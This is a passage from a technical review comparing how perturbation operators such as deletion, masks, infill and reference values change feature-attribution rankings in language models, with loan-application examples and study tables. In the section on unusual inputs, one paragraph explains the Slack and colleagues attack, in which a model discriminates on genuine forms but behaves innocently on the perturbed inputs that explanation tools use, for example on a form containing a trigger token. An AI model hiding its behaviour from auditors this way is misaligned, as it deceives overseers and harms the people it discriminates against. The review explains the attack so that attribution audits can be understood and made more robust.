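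The comparison of operators covers only two of the study's eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, each counted as a separate model. The table shows the average necessity of the features that Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 named first, second and third. Necessity is the share of trials in which changing a feature changed the output.

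| Task | Operator | Named first | Named second | Named third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Contrast substitution | 0.615 | 0.438 | 0.322 |
| Adviser | "[UNKNOWN]" marker | 0.531 | 0.335 | 0.254 |
| Risk | Similar-value substitution | 0.311 | 0.331 | 0.307 |

In the adviser task, contrast substitution gave higher scores at all three positions, and scores fell from the first position to the third with both operators. Pawar and colleagues conclude that the operator changes the size of the scores but not their descending order.

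On a second set of adviser cases, contrast substitution gave an average of 0.573 for the feature named first, which differs by 0.04 from its average on the first set. This difference is a rough measure of the noise. The two operators differed by 0.08 on the same cases, so the operator probably does affect the scores, but not by much here.

Similar-value substitution had a larger effect. In the second set of adviser cases, it lowered the average for the feature named first from 0.573 to 0.412, although scores still fell from the first-named feature to the third. In the risk task, it lowered that average from 0.706 to 0.311 and removed the descending pattern, leaving the averages too close to distinguish the risk a model named first from the one it named third. This operator rewrites a risky passage as another example of the same risk, so most of the information survives. Nearly a third of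 these rewrites still changed the rating, since a change of one point counts.

In the adviser task, scores show the same descending pattern under both operators, but the operators may still order the features differently for individual clients. The table groups scores by the position in which the model named a feature, so "named first" may be age for one client and income for the next. Averaging over clients can hide disagreement between the operators, as it did for the two loan applicants whose income and debt had the same average scores under both operators but opposite orders within each application. Real data are unlikely to be this extreme, but the published averages cannot rule it out. They also omit the 15 client fields that the model did not name, so one of those fields could rank first with contrast substitution and tenth with a marker without changing the averages.

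The study also shows that a correlation can be strong across averages but weak within single responses. Across the 18 client fields, the correlation between how often models named a field and its average necessity was 0.90. Within single responses, the correlation between the order in which a model named its three fields and their necessity averaged only 0.35, the same as if 35% of responses had a perfect order and the rest a random one. The difference is partly because the first figure covers all 18 fields, including many that hardly matter, while the second covers only three that the model considered important.

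### Necessity, sufficiency and the model's own ranking

In the adviser task, the ranking of the three named features by necessity agreed only weakly with their ranking by sufficiency. Both the operator and the scoring rule differed between the two rankings. The reported correlations exclude responses in which all three features tied on necessity or on sufficiency.

The next table shows how well each model's stated order matched its scores. The values are average Spearman correlations over the three named features.

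| Model | Adviser, necessity | Adviser, sufficiency | Risk, necessity | Risk, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
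| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The choice of score affects which model appears to explain itself best. In the adviser task, Sonnet 5 ranks first of the eight models on necessity but sixth on sufficiency. The two rankings of the models have a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.98 in the risk task, where both scores come from deleting text. We would expect this difference if the change of operator mattered, but the tasks also differ in the number and type of features.

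Conclusions about omitted features also depend on which score is used. In the risk task, 25.8% of responses left out a feature that scored higher on necessity than at least one feature they named, compared with only 8.9% on sufficiency. In the adviser task, the figures are almost the same, at 57.6% for necessity and 58.1% for sufficiency. Some of these omissions will occur by chance, especially in the adviser task, because the comparison is between the highest of 15 scores and the lowest of three, and each score comes from three trials.

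### Whether an explanation passes under both operators

Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations from two attribution methods, attention and gradients, on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 500 examples from each of four English tasks: judging the sentiment of short film reviews (SST-2) and long ones (IMDB), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and sorting news by topic (AG News).

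For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that the method ranked highest and applied an operator to the rest. The operator was either deletion or retrieval infill, which inserts tokens from other examples. They then calculated how much of the original prediction survived:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty})},$$

where $s$ is the prediction score, and the empty input shows which way the model leans with no text to judge. In their film-review example, the score is 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72 with deletion and 0.61 with infill. Retention is therefore 0.79 with deletion and 0.39 with infill.

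The last step is to repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. In this example, it is 92% with deletion and 68% with infill. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, near-random from 50% to 55%, and anti-faithful below 50%.

The random sets matter because removing almost anything damages the output, so a large effect alone is not evidence. Basu and Chakraborty showed this in 120 tests on the written reasoning steps of larger models. They compared their win rate with the raw score from the ERASER benchmark, which measures how much the output suffers when the supposedly important parts are removed. The two methods led to different conclusions in 53 tests, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable.

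The table gives the win rates for attention, with deletion first and infill second. Bold marks the cases where switching operators moved the win rate across the 55% threshold.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | **60.6 → 52.4** | 44.0 → 38.3 | 64.0 → 68.2 | 70.8 → 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 → 45.5 | 50.3 → 49.4 | 66.6 → 65.5 | **57.0 → 51.1** |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 → 52.7 | 71.3 → 91.8 | **86.4 → 42.6** | 56.0 → 56.9 |
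| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 → 51.5 | **52.5 → 75.3** | 85.2 → 74.0 | 47.5 → 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 → 59.6 | 94.9 → 96.3 | 77.3 → 77.5 | 62.2 → 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 → 56.1 | 83.8 → 89.8 | 71.1 → 67.5 | 51.7 → 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | **62.2 → 53.9** | 84.6 → 80.5 | 63.7 → 65.5 | 49.4 → 46.7 |

The verdict crossed the threshold in five of the 28 cases, or 18%. That count depends partly on the threshold, and would be three at 50% and six at 60%.

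The median gap is about three points. Only four gaps exceed ten points, all of them in the two Llama models, and the largest is 44 points, for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Qwen's win rate moved by only 0.2 points on the same task with the same operators, so one model's result is a poor predictor of another's.

Three of the five crossings involve gaps of six to eight points. Basu and Chakraborty publish 95% confidence intervals for a few of their win rates, extending roughly two to six points on either side. If the intervals extended five points on either side, those for deletion and infill would overlap in all three crossings. Because both operators used the same texts, a paired test might still find a difference. The other two crossings, both in Llama models, are too large to be explained by this kind of noise.

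### Short texts, long texts and other languages

Deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of the 21 comparisons on the three tasks with short texts. On the long IMDB reviews, infill gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves badly degraded text, while infill preserves the review's length. Because the operator with the higher win rate varies, adding a fixed correction cannot convert results from one operator to the other.

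The study also covers sentiment tasks in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. Deletion and infill both produced valid output in 39 of the 42 combinations of model and language. In nine of these (23%), switching between the two operators moved the win rate for attention across the 55% threshold. Four of the nine were in Chinese, where only six models could be compared. The largest drop was for DeepSeek in German, from 43.2% to 12.0%, but this is not a crossing because both values are below 55%.

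### Mask tokens in GPT-2

A smaller test with 100 short reviews compared deleting tokens with replacing them with either an "unknown" token or a padding token. For GPT-2, attention beat random tokens 59.8% of the time with deletion, but 12.9% with the unknown token and 13.4% with padding. The rates for gradients were 52.8%, 22.0% and 21.6%. Attention was therefore nearly faithful under deletion, but did much worse than random tokens under either replacement.

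Ties may contribute to this result, because the win rate counts them as losses and so would fall if masking made the model give the same output no matter which tokens were kept. The degenerate outputs that led Basu and Chakraborty to leave masks out of their main comparison do not fully explain the result. If masking simply made the output erratic, it would affect the explanation and the random sets equally, and the win rate would be near 50%.

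The two masks gave almost identical results, but both were very different from deletion. A study that compared only two kinds of mask would have found that results depended little on the operator.

### How the wording of the prompt compares

Basu and Chakraborty also varied the instructions around the text, again with GPT-2. They tried five wordings for short reviews and three for each of the other tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest values across wordings.

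| Task | Accuracy | Attention win rate | Gradient win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52–74% | 43–73% | 46–65% |
| IMDB | 2–42% | 35–75% | 33–75% |
| AG News | 47–73% | 59–71% | 47–68% |
| e-SNLI | 31–34% | 64–96% | 15–69% |

For attention, the spread across wordings is 12 to 41 points. Switching GPT-2 from deletion to infill moved the same four win rates by only two to eight points. The difference is large enough to suggest that, for GPT-2, wording matters at least as much as the choice between these operators, even though a range over several wordings will be wider than the gap between two operators. An auditor who tests the loan prompt with several operators but one set of instructions could miss the effect of wording.

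GPT-2's low accuracy is a reason for caution, because explanations of a model that cannot do the task may be unusually unstable. On e-SNLI, which has three possible answers, GPT-2 did no better than guessing with any wording. On IMDB, it was right between 2% and 42% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With the standard wording, attention's win rate on SST-2 is also 72.7% here, against at most 60.6% in the main results, so some of the spread may come from differences other than wording.

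Two more choices had effects of a similar size. Increasing the share of tokens kept from 10% to 50% raised attention's win rate on German text with GPT-2 from 47% to 67%. On 50 arithmetic problems, a DeepSeek reasoning model had a necessity score of 0.13 when the features were single tokens and 0.80 when they were whole reasoning steps. Basu and Chakraborty describe feature size as a choice of operator too, but it changes what the analyst removes rather than what replaces it.

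### What the verdicts imply about rankings

This study ranks the tokens once, by attention or gradients, and uses deletion and infill only to test that ranking. The drop from 86.4% to 42.6% therefore does not mean that any token changed rank.

The win rates give indirect evidence that feature rankings depend on the operator. If an explanation beats 46 of 50 random sets with deletion but only 34 with infill, at least 12 sets that scored below the explanation's tokens with deletion no longer do so with infill. Changing the operator has therefore changed how those sets rank against the explanation's tokens. Leave-one-out, keep-only and Shapley scores all come from comparing the output for different sets of features, so an operator that reorders sets could well reorder single features. The win rates don't measure how often that happens, and large gaps in win rate were rare outside the Llama models.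 All seven models are small by current standards, and none of the 28 comparisons involves a prompt with labelled fields.

### The order of attribution methods

Liu and colleagues compared five gradient-based attribution methods on six models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Two are established methods, integrated gradients and input × gradient (each token's embedding multiplied by its gradient). Liu and colleagues developed the other three, which measure the effect of a small change in each token. Semantic Scope measures the effect on a chosen next word, Fisher Scope on the whole distribution over next words, and Temperature Scope on the model's confidence.

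Each method was tested by removing the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens that it ranked highest and averaging the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. A larger fall means a better method. The test used 1,000 passages each from LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a story passage, and IWSLT2017, where it completes an English translation of a German text. The whole test was run twice, with the embeddings of the removed tokens replaced first by zeros and then by the embedding of a padding token.

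The table shows the average falls on the translation task for two of the models, including the one where the order changed most.

| Method | LLaMA 3B, zeros | LLaMA 3B, padding | Gemma 4B, zeros | Gemma 4B, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher Scope | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| Semantic Scope | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.42 |
| Input × gradient | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Temperature Scope | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
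| Integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| Random tokens | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The order of the methods was very stable for the LLaMA and Qwen models. Four models and two datasets give eight comparisons of ten method pairs each. To two decimal places, only one of the 80 pairs reversed, and its two methods were 0.01 apart with both operators. The sizes of the scores changed much more than the order, with larger falls for every method under padding.

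The Gemma models behaved differently. For the 4-billion-parameter model on translation, integrated gradients came first with zeros and tied for last with padding, while Temperature Scope went from last to first. Six of the ten pairs of methods reversed order. The gaps between methods are small with padding, but a lead of 0.06 is several times the standard error of about 0.01. For the 1-billion-parameter model, all five methods were within 0.02 of each other with padding on both datasets, so their order in those tests means little.

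Liu and colleagues conclude that the advantage of their Scopes over the established methods is robust to the choice of operator. Their results support this, since one of the Scopes had the best average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset with zeros, and the best or joint best in all 12 with padding. But zeros and padding are closely related, as both keep the prompt's length and put an uninformative vector in each gap. The check therefore does not show whether the advantage would hold with deletion or with realistic replacement words.

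The order of methods can change when the operators are less similar, as some are in the ICE results. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention was slightly ahead of gradients with deletion, at 86.4% against 83.7%. With infill, attention fell to 42.6% while gradients stayed at 83.4%. In the GPT-2 test, attention was ahead with deletion, but gradients were ahead with both masks.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* recommends comparing methods only under identical perturbations, since the results depend on the operator. It accordingly uses replacement to remove the top-ranked tokens for its own method and five others. This comparison is fair to each method under replacement, but the results for Llama 3.2 show that a different method may win under another operator.

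## Why do different operators give different rankings?

Two operators can rank the same features differently even when the analyst knows exactly how the model works. Suppose a lender's model scores applications with the formula

$$f = 3 \times \text{income} + 1 \times \text{employment},$$

and our applicant has a value of 1 on both, for a score of 4. Replacing each value with zero lowers the score by 3 for income and by 1 for employment, so income ranks first. Now replace each value with the population average, which is 0.9 for income and 0 for employment. The score falls by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for income and by 1 for employment, and the order reverses. Nothing here is noisy, and both rankings are correct.

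### Different reference values

In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ changes the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight, $x_i$ the applicant's value and $r_i$ the replacement, or reference value. Only the weight is a property of the model. The applicant above has an ordinary income and an unusually long job history, so a comparison with typical applicants puts employment first, although the model gives income three times the weight. The sign can change too. If the average income were 1.2, replacing our applicant's income with it would raise the score by 0.6.

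Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference value is a fault only if researchers leave the reference unstated or present their result as independent of it. Otherwise, each reference gives the answer to a different question. This is right for the linear model, where the meaning of each comparison is clear, but it is less helpful to an analyst who used zero because it was the software's default.

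When a model is non-linear, replacing a feature with one typical value can also give a different score from replacing it with many real ones. Suppose a model approves anyone who earns at least £25,000. Our applicant earns £42,000, and replacing this with the average of £31,000 doesn't change the decision, so income scores zero. If 30% of other applicants earn less than £25,000, replacing it with the income of a randomly chosen other applicant changes the decision in 30% of draws, so income scores 0.30. A postcode that scores 0.10 under both operators would rank above income under the first and below it under the second.

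### Markers that carry meaning

A missing-value marker removes a value and adds a statement that it is missing. In the linear model, suppose that "employment: [UNKNOWN]" lowers the applicant's score by 4 points, on top of the effect of losing the value, perhaps because the lender insists on proof of work, while a marker in the income field has no extra effect. The effects are then 3 for income and 1 + 4 = 5 for employment.

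A marker changes the ranking only if the marker itself lowers the score by different amounts in different fields. If it lowered the score by 4 points in every field, the measured effects would be 7 for income and 5 for employment, and income would still rank first. To separate the marker's effect from employment's contribution, the analyst can apply the marker to applicants with different job histories. If those histories contributed 0, 1 and 2 points, the measured effects would be 4, 5 and 6. The marker accounts for all 4 points in the first case, because employment contributed nothing.

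The meaning of a marker is not always obvious. In Basu and Chakraborty's GPT-2 test, the "unknown" and padding tokens gave almost identical results, and both differed greatly from deletion. The standard GPT-2 software uses the end-of-text marker as its unknown token, and analysts commonly use the same marker for padding. The two masks may therefore have been the same token, which in mid-sentence could cause the model to respond as if a new document were starting.

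### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution input can change the output for reasons unrelated to the removed content. The score of feature $i$ is then $c_i + e_i$, where $c_i$ is the effect of losing the feature's content and $e_i$ is the effect of the input being out of distribution. If $e_i is the same for every feature, the ranking is the same as it would be from $c_i$ alone. But if $c_1 > c_2$, feature 2 still ranks above feature 1 when $e_2 - e_1 > c_1 - c_2$.

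Perturbation is unlikely to disturb all features equally, because some fields are easier to make absurd than others. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, point out that shuffling values between records can produce retired children and people who finished school before they were born. In their illustration, two features have a correlation of 0.95, and shuffling one of them creates points far from any real record. Correlated features are the most likely to produce such unrealistic records when shuffled, whatever their importance.

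For example, suppose a model ignores age on every realistic application but lowers the probability of "approve" by 0.50 when the age and the employment length contradict each other. Our applicant has worked for six years, and 10% of the bank's applicants are under 22. Replacing the applicant's age with one drawn from another applicant creates a contradiction in about one draw in ten, so age scores 0.05. If postcode scores 0.03, age outranks it. Replacing age with the average of 41 creates no contradiction, so age scores zero and ranks below postcode. An auditor using the first operator would correctly report that the model considers age, even though age affects its output only on unrealistic applications.

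A developer could also exploit this deliberately. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model can be trained to discriminate on real data while LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations of it. The attack works because both tools query the model with unrealistic inputs, and the model can behave differently on those. For example, a lender's model could use postcode on every genuine form but ignore it on any form containing a random token such as "£lantern". Perturbing the forms with random tokens would then rank postcode last, while substituting plausible postcodes could rank it first.

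### Information left behind

Operators also differ in how much of a feature's information they remove. Deleting a value but keeping its label may leave some behind. Suppose that having any debt lowers the probability of "approve" by 0.20, that the amount owed lowers it by a further 0.10, and that the form lists "Existing debt" only for people who have some. Deleting only the amount still shows that the person has debt, so debt scores 0.10. Deleting the whole line removes both facts, so debt scores 0.30. An income field that scores 0.20 either way ranks above debt when only the amount is deleted and below it when the whole line is deleted.

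More often, the other fields still contain information about the deleted one. When the income line is missing, a language model may respond as if the applicant had whatever income the remaining fields suggest. If that income is 0.9 in the linear model, deleting the line has an effect of 3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3, the same as replacing the income with 0.9. If nothing else in the form indicates employment and the model treats it as zero, employment scores 1. Deletion therefore also uses a reference value, but the analyst doesn't choose it or know what it is.

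Conditional filling-in builds this dependence into the test, and the definitions that Borgonovo and colleagues give show how much it matters over a whole population. For a linear model that predicts the outcome perfectly, with squared error as the loss, the importance of a feature with weight $w$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$\text{free shuffling: } 2w^2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{conditional: } 2w^2\sigma^2(1-R^2),$$

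where $R^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that the other features predict. With weights of 3 and 1 and a variance of 1, free shuffling gives income 18 and employment 2. If debt, postcode and the other fields predict 95% of the variation in income but none of the variation in employment, the conditional scores are 0.9 and 2. The order reverses once $R^2$ for income exceeds 8/9.

A replacement can also preserve some of the original feature's information, for example when the new value is similar to the old one. If an operator removes only half of one feature's information but all of another's, the first feature will look less important than it is.

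### Changes in length and position

Deleting a line moves every later line up. Suppose a model doubles the contribution of whichever field comes first. If income comes first and contributes 2, and employment comes second and contributes 3, the score is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

| Change | Score afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blank income, keep its place | 3 | 4 |
| Blank employment, keep its place | 4 | 3 |
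| Delete the income line | 6 | 1 |
| Delete the employment line | 4 | 3 |

Income ranks first when the analyst replaces its line with a blank. When the analyst deletes the line instead, the employment line moves up and contributes twice as much, which offsets most of the loss from removing income.

Real models do not follow such a simple rule, and there is little direct evidence for this kind of effect. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that infill helps long texts by preserving their length, which is consistent with such an effect. But infill also inserts stray words, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of those words.

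### Redundancy and contradiction

Features are redundant when they carry the same information. Let A be the line "Employment length: 6 years", B an added line, "Same employer for the past six years", and C the loan purpose. The output is 1 if A or B is present, plus 0.4 if C is present. As with income and employment length in the earlier example, deleting only A or only B doesn't change the output.

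Reversing A to "Employment length: none" makes it contradict B, and the model may then disregard both lines. Suppose the model gives the 1 point only when both lines confirm the steady job, and reversing C still lowers the score by 0.4. Reversing A then lowers the score by 1, so A ranks above C. Either line is enough for the point when the other is deleted, but not when the other is reversed.

| Scoring rule | Deletion: A, B, C | Reversal: A, B, C |
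|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0.4 | 1, 1, 0.4 |
| Keep-only | 1, 1, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0.4 |
| Shapley | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 |

With leave-one-out scoring, C ranks first under deletion and last under reversal. With keep-only scoring, it ranks last under deletion and first under reversal. The Shapley values are the same under both operators because averaging over all orders gives each line half of the credit. This result depends on the example's symmetry and isn't guaranteed in general, but the example shows that the choice of operator can look important under one scoring rule and irrelevant under another.

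In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) found the same kind of interaction in small networks whose rule was known. They trained a network to recognize strings whose first two symbols match, and it reached perfect accuracy. Only those two symbols matter, so a correct ranking of all pairs of symbols puts that pair first. Their measure is 1 if that pair always ranks first and about 0.5 if the order is random.

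| Method | Zeros | Symbols from valid strings | Symbols from invalid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the pair | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Keep only the pair | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The keep-only method worked when it started from an invalid string, because restoring the matching pair is the one change that always repairs such a string, whereas a valid string has nothing to repair. Removal needed valid strings, and the Shapley version worked with either. These results only rank pairs in a toy language, but the right ranking is known, unlike in most evidence on this subject.

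In ordinary prompts, the effect of replacing one token alone is less predictive of the joint effect of replacing many tokens when more of the prompt is replaced. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) compares the two effects and finds that Spearman's rho between them falls from 0.645 when 90% of the prompt tokens stay in place to 0.432 when only 10% do. These correlations concern which positions in the response the changes affect, not how the prompt tokens rank. They still suggest why leave-one-out scores, which keep nearly all of the prompt, can differ from keep-only scores, which replace nearly all of it.

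### The RISE study

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* makes redundancy its main subject and proposes a score called RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation). It divides a prompt into units, such as instructions, retrieved passages and the question, and scores each by

$$\text{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{I(C_i;\, T \mid C_{-i})}{\sum_j I(C_j;\, T \mid C_{-j})},$$

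where $T$ is the model's output and $C_{-i}$ is the rest of the prompt. The quantity $I$, conditional mutual information, measures how much unit $C_i$ reveals about the output to someone who already knows the rest.

The paper explains its aim with a traveller who gets the same directions from two people. It argues that the first person deserves the credit and the second, who added nothing, deserves almost none. The formula instead gives exact duplicates the same score, which the paper proves is zero, just as A and B both score zero when the analyst deletes one at a time. This also contradicts the paper's claim that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original units unchanged, because adding an exact copy of a unit that scores above zero reduces the original's score to zero.

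The researchers duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the context in prompts from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. They compared scores only where GPT-2's answer stayed the same. Across 20 examples, the average rank correlation (rho) between rankings before and after the change was 0.81 for perturbation, 0.68 for attention and 0.31 for RISE. Perturbation rankings therefore changed somewhat even though the answer did not. On a measure of how much each method splits credit across copies, where lower is better, attention scored 0.29, RISE 0.50 and perturbation 0.73.

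These numbers deserve little weight. A breakdown by type of change gives RISE a rho of 0.69 for paraphrases, 0.72 for reordering and 0.74 for duplication, all incompatible with an overall 0.31. It also gives splitting scores of 0.06 to 0.10 instead of 0.50. In a separate test with 30 examples, RISE and leave-one-out have identical results to the last digit. The study also changed the prompt, not the operator, so it supports redundancy as a source of instability but doesn't show that two operators would disagree.

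In one of the paper's examples, the prompt contained a system instruction, three context passages and a question. Perturbation gave the question 0.92 of the credit and one passage the remaining 0.08, while RISE gave the question almost nothing and the same passage 0.39. The paper regards the first result as a failure, because removing the question spoils the answer whatever the passages contain. But the model cannot answer without the question, so the result is unhelpful only for finding out which passage supplied the answer.

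### When operators should agree

Two operators should give similar rankings when the model's outputs are nearly the same under both, even if the replacements look different to a person. Suppose the outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every feature. If importance is the absolute change from the original output, each feature's score also differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the operators. Two features whose scores are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart under one operator therefore keep their order under the other. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, an income score of 0.30 and a debt score of 0.20 cannot change places, but scores of 0.30 and 0.27 can.

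In a study of grammar in language models, agreement between operators depended on this condition. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, identified the 1% of internal units that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. They disabled those units, once by setting them to zero and once by setting them to an average activation, and measured how much worse the model became at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

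In five of the models, the accuracy losses from replacing activations with zero and from replacing them with their average had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. The average activations in these models were about 0.0001 or smaller, so the two operators inserted almost the same number. The correlation was lower in Gemma (0.766) and GPT2-XL (0.541). In GPT2-XL, the averages were often well away from zero.

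Across all the models, disabling the chosen units caused a mean loss of 7.61 points with zeros and 7.88 with averages, so the mean alone would have hidden the disagreement in GPT2-XL. Disabling random units caused a loss of 1.68 points with zeros but 5.82 with averages. The gap between chosen and random units, which is the evidence that the chosen units are special, therefore shrank from about 6 points to 2.

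This experiment tests units inside a model rather than features of a prompt, and it compares losses across grammatical phenomena rather than how the units rank. It supports the principle that similar replacements give similar results, but it doesn't show which prompt operators are similar.

Whether a replacement is neutral can also depend on the model. Zeros did poorly in Jumelet and Zuidema's toy networks, but not in RoBERTa, an encoder model they tested to see whether it links each word to its grammatical parent. When they removed pairs of words, zeros scored 0.70 and padding 0.76, compared with 0.52 for words drawn at random by frequency and 0.49 for words drawn together from real text. Jumelet and Zuidema infer that zero is closer to a neutral value in RoBERTa's embeddings. This evidence is weaker than for the toy language, because nobody knows whether RoBERTa should rely on grammatical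 parents.

### Artefacts and different questions

Some of these causes make operators measure different things, as zero and the average do in the linear model. Others are artefacts of how the analyst made the change. An analyst can tell them apart by making the same change in another way. If "[UNKNOWN]", "not provided" and "n/a" all give employment the same score, the model is responding to missing information, which a lender with incomplete forms may want to know about. If the three scores differ widely, the wording is causing the difference.

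To estimate how much of a score comes from unusual replacement text, the analyst can add that text without removing anything. Suppose replacing the loan purpose, "car repair", with a nonsense word lowers the probability of "approve" by 0.25, while adding the same word after "car repair" lowers it by 0.15. Most of the score then probably reflects the nonsense word. Subtracting 0.15 from 0.25 only approximates the effect of removing the purpose, since the two effects may interact.

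| Cause | Usual status | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value | Different questions | The disagreement disappears when both operators insert the same value |
| Meaning of the marker | Either | The cost remains when the field had nothing to lose; rewording shows whether the phrase matters |
| Unusual input | Artefact | The output moves when the odd text is added and the original value stays |
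| Information in other fields | Different questions | The score rises when related fields are removed too |
| Information in the label or replacement | Artefact, if the aim was full removal | A reader or model can guess the original value from what was put in its place |
| Length and position | Artefact, in most uses | A blank line in the deleted field's place restores the other ranking |
| Redundancy | Different questions | Removing both copies has a large effect, though removing either has none |

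Sarpong and Commey propose a similar sequence for disagreements between attribution methods. The analyst checks that both methods explain the same output for the same features, then compares their reference values and definitions of absence, then estimates the sampling error. The methods substantively disagree only if all of these match. For two operators, the sequence stops at the second step, because they define absence differently by construction. It shows that the operators may measure different things, but not whether the gap in their scores comes from such a difference or from a stray word.

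The 44-point gap between deletion and infill that Basu and Chakraborty found for Llama 3.2 could have more than one cause. Deletion shortened the text, while infill added borrowed words, some of which may have hinted at an answer. Repeating the infill with several sets of borrowed words would show how much the choice of words matters. Using a fixed neutral word instead would help separate the effect of the words' content from the effect of text length.

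## Can one operator be shown to be better than the others?

An artefact is a fault in the measurement, so an operator that produces fewer artefacts is arguably better. Researchers have preferred particular operators because the altered inputs look natural, the model has trained on such inputs, the operator detects a feature planted in the prompt, or its rankings do well in another perturbation test.

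### Keeping the input natural

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explained why unnatural inputs matter. If a model becomes less confident when a mask token replaces a word, the replacement caused the change, even if the model had never seen the token before. But people expect the importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, and the response to an unfamiliar input depends heavily on accidents such as the random starting values of the model's weights. Hase and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on single words, each labelled positive or negative. Masking the word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, so every importance score depends on the model's answer to an input that it had no data to learn from.

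One study trained ten copies each of two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on short film reviews (SST-2) and on judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). The researchers then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with each of five operators and measured the fall in accuracy. They attributed any difference between operators to how unnatural the resulting inputs were, since the removed tokens were the same.

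Mask tokens and blocked attention did best. The better of the two beat the third-best operator by a maximum of 1.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the model and dataset. With BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens. With RoBERTa on the same reviews, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention. Another operator used a language model to fill the gaps and averaged the classifier's predictions over the possible fillings. It was regularly more than ten points behind the best operator, although its text should have been the most natural.

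That last result suggests that accuracy is a poor measure of naturalness. If an analyst blanks out "dull" in "a dull film", a language model may fill the gap with "great", which reads well but points to the wrong answer. A mask token adds no such evidence. The test therefore favours operators that don't mislead the model being explained, which is useful to know but doesn't show that the operators produce natural text.

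BERT and RoBERTa also learned to fill in masks during their original training, so results from them may not apply to chat models. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested Gemma, an autoregressive model with two billion parameters. They used an instruction-tuned version from the developer and versions they fine-tuned themselves for single classification tasks.

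Their operator is an editor, a second language model that rewrites the tokens an attribution method ranks highest. The editor receives the text with the top 10% of tokens masked and the label to which Gemma gave the second-highest probability, then fills the gaps to change Gemma's answer to that label. If Gemma's answer stays the same, the step is repeated with 20%, and so on up to 50%. The attribution method that lets the editor change the answer by rewriting the fewest tokens counts as the most faithful.

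Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an altered text as out of distribution if Gemma assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original texts. The table gives the share of altered film reviews that were out of distribution by this measure, as a range over three attribution methods.

| Replacement | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Text from one of three editors | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
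| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Unknown token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

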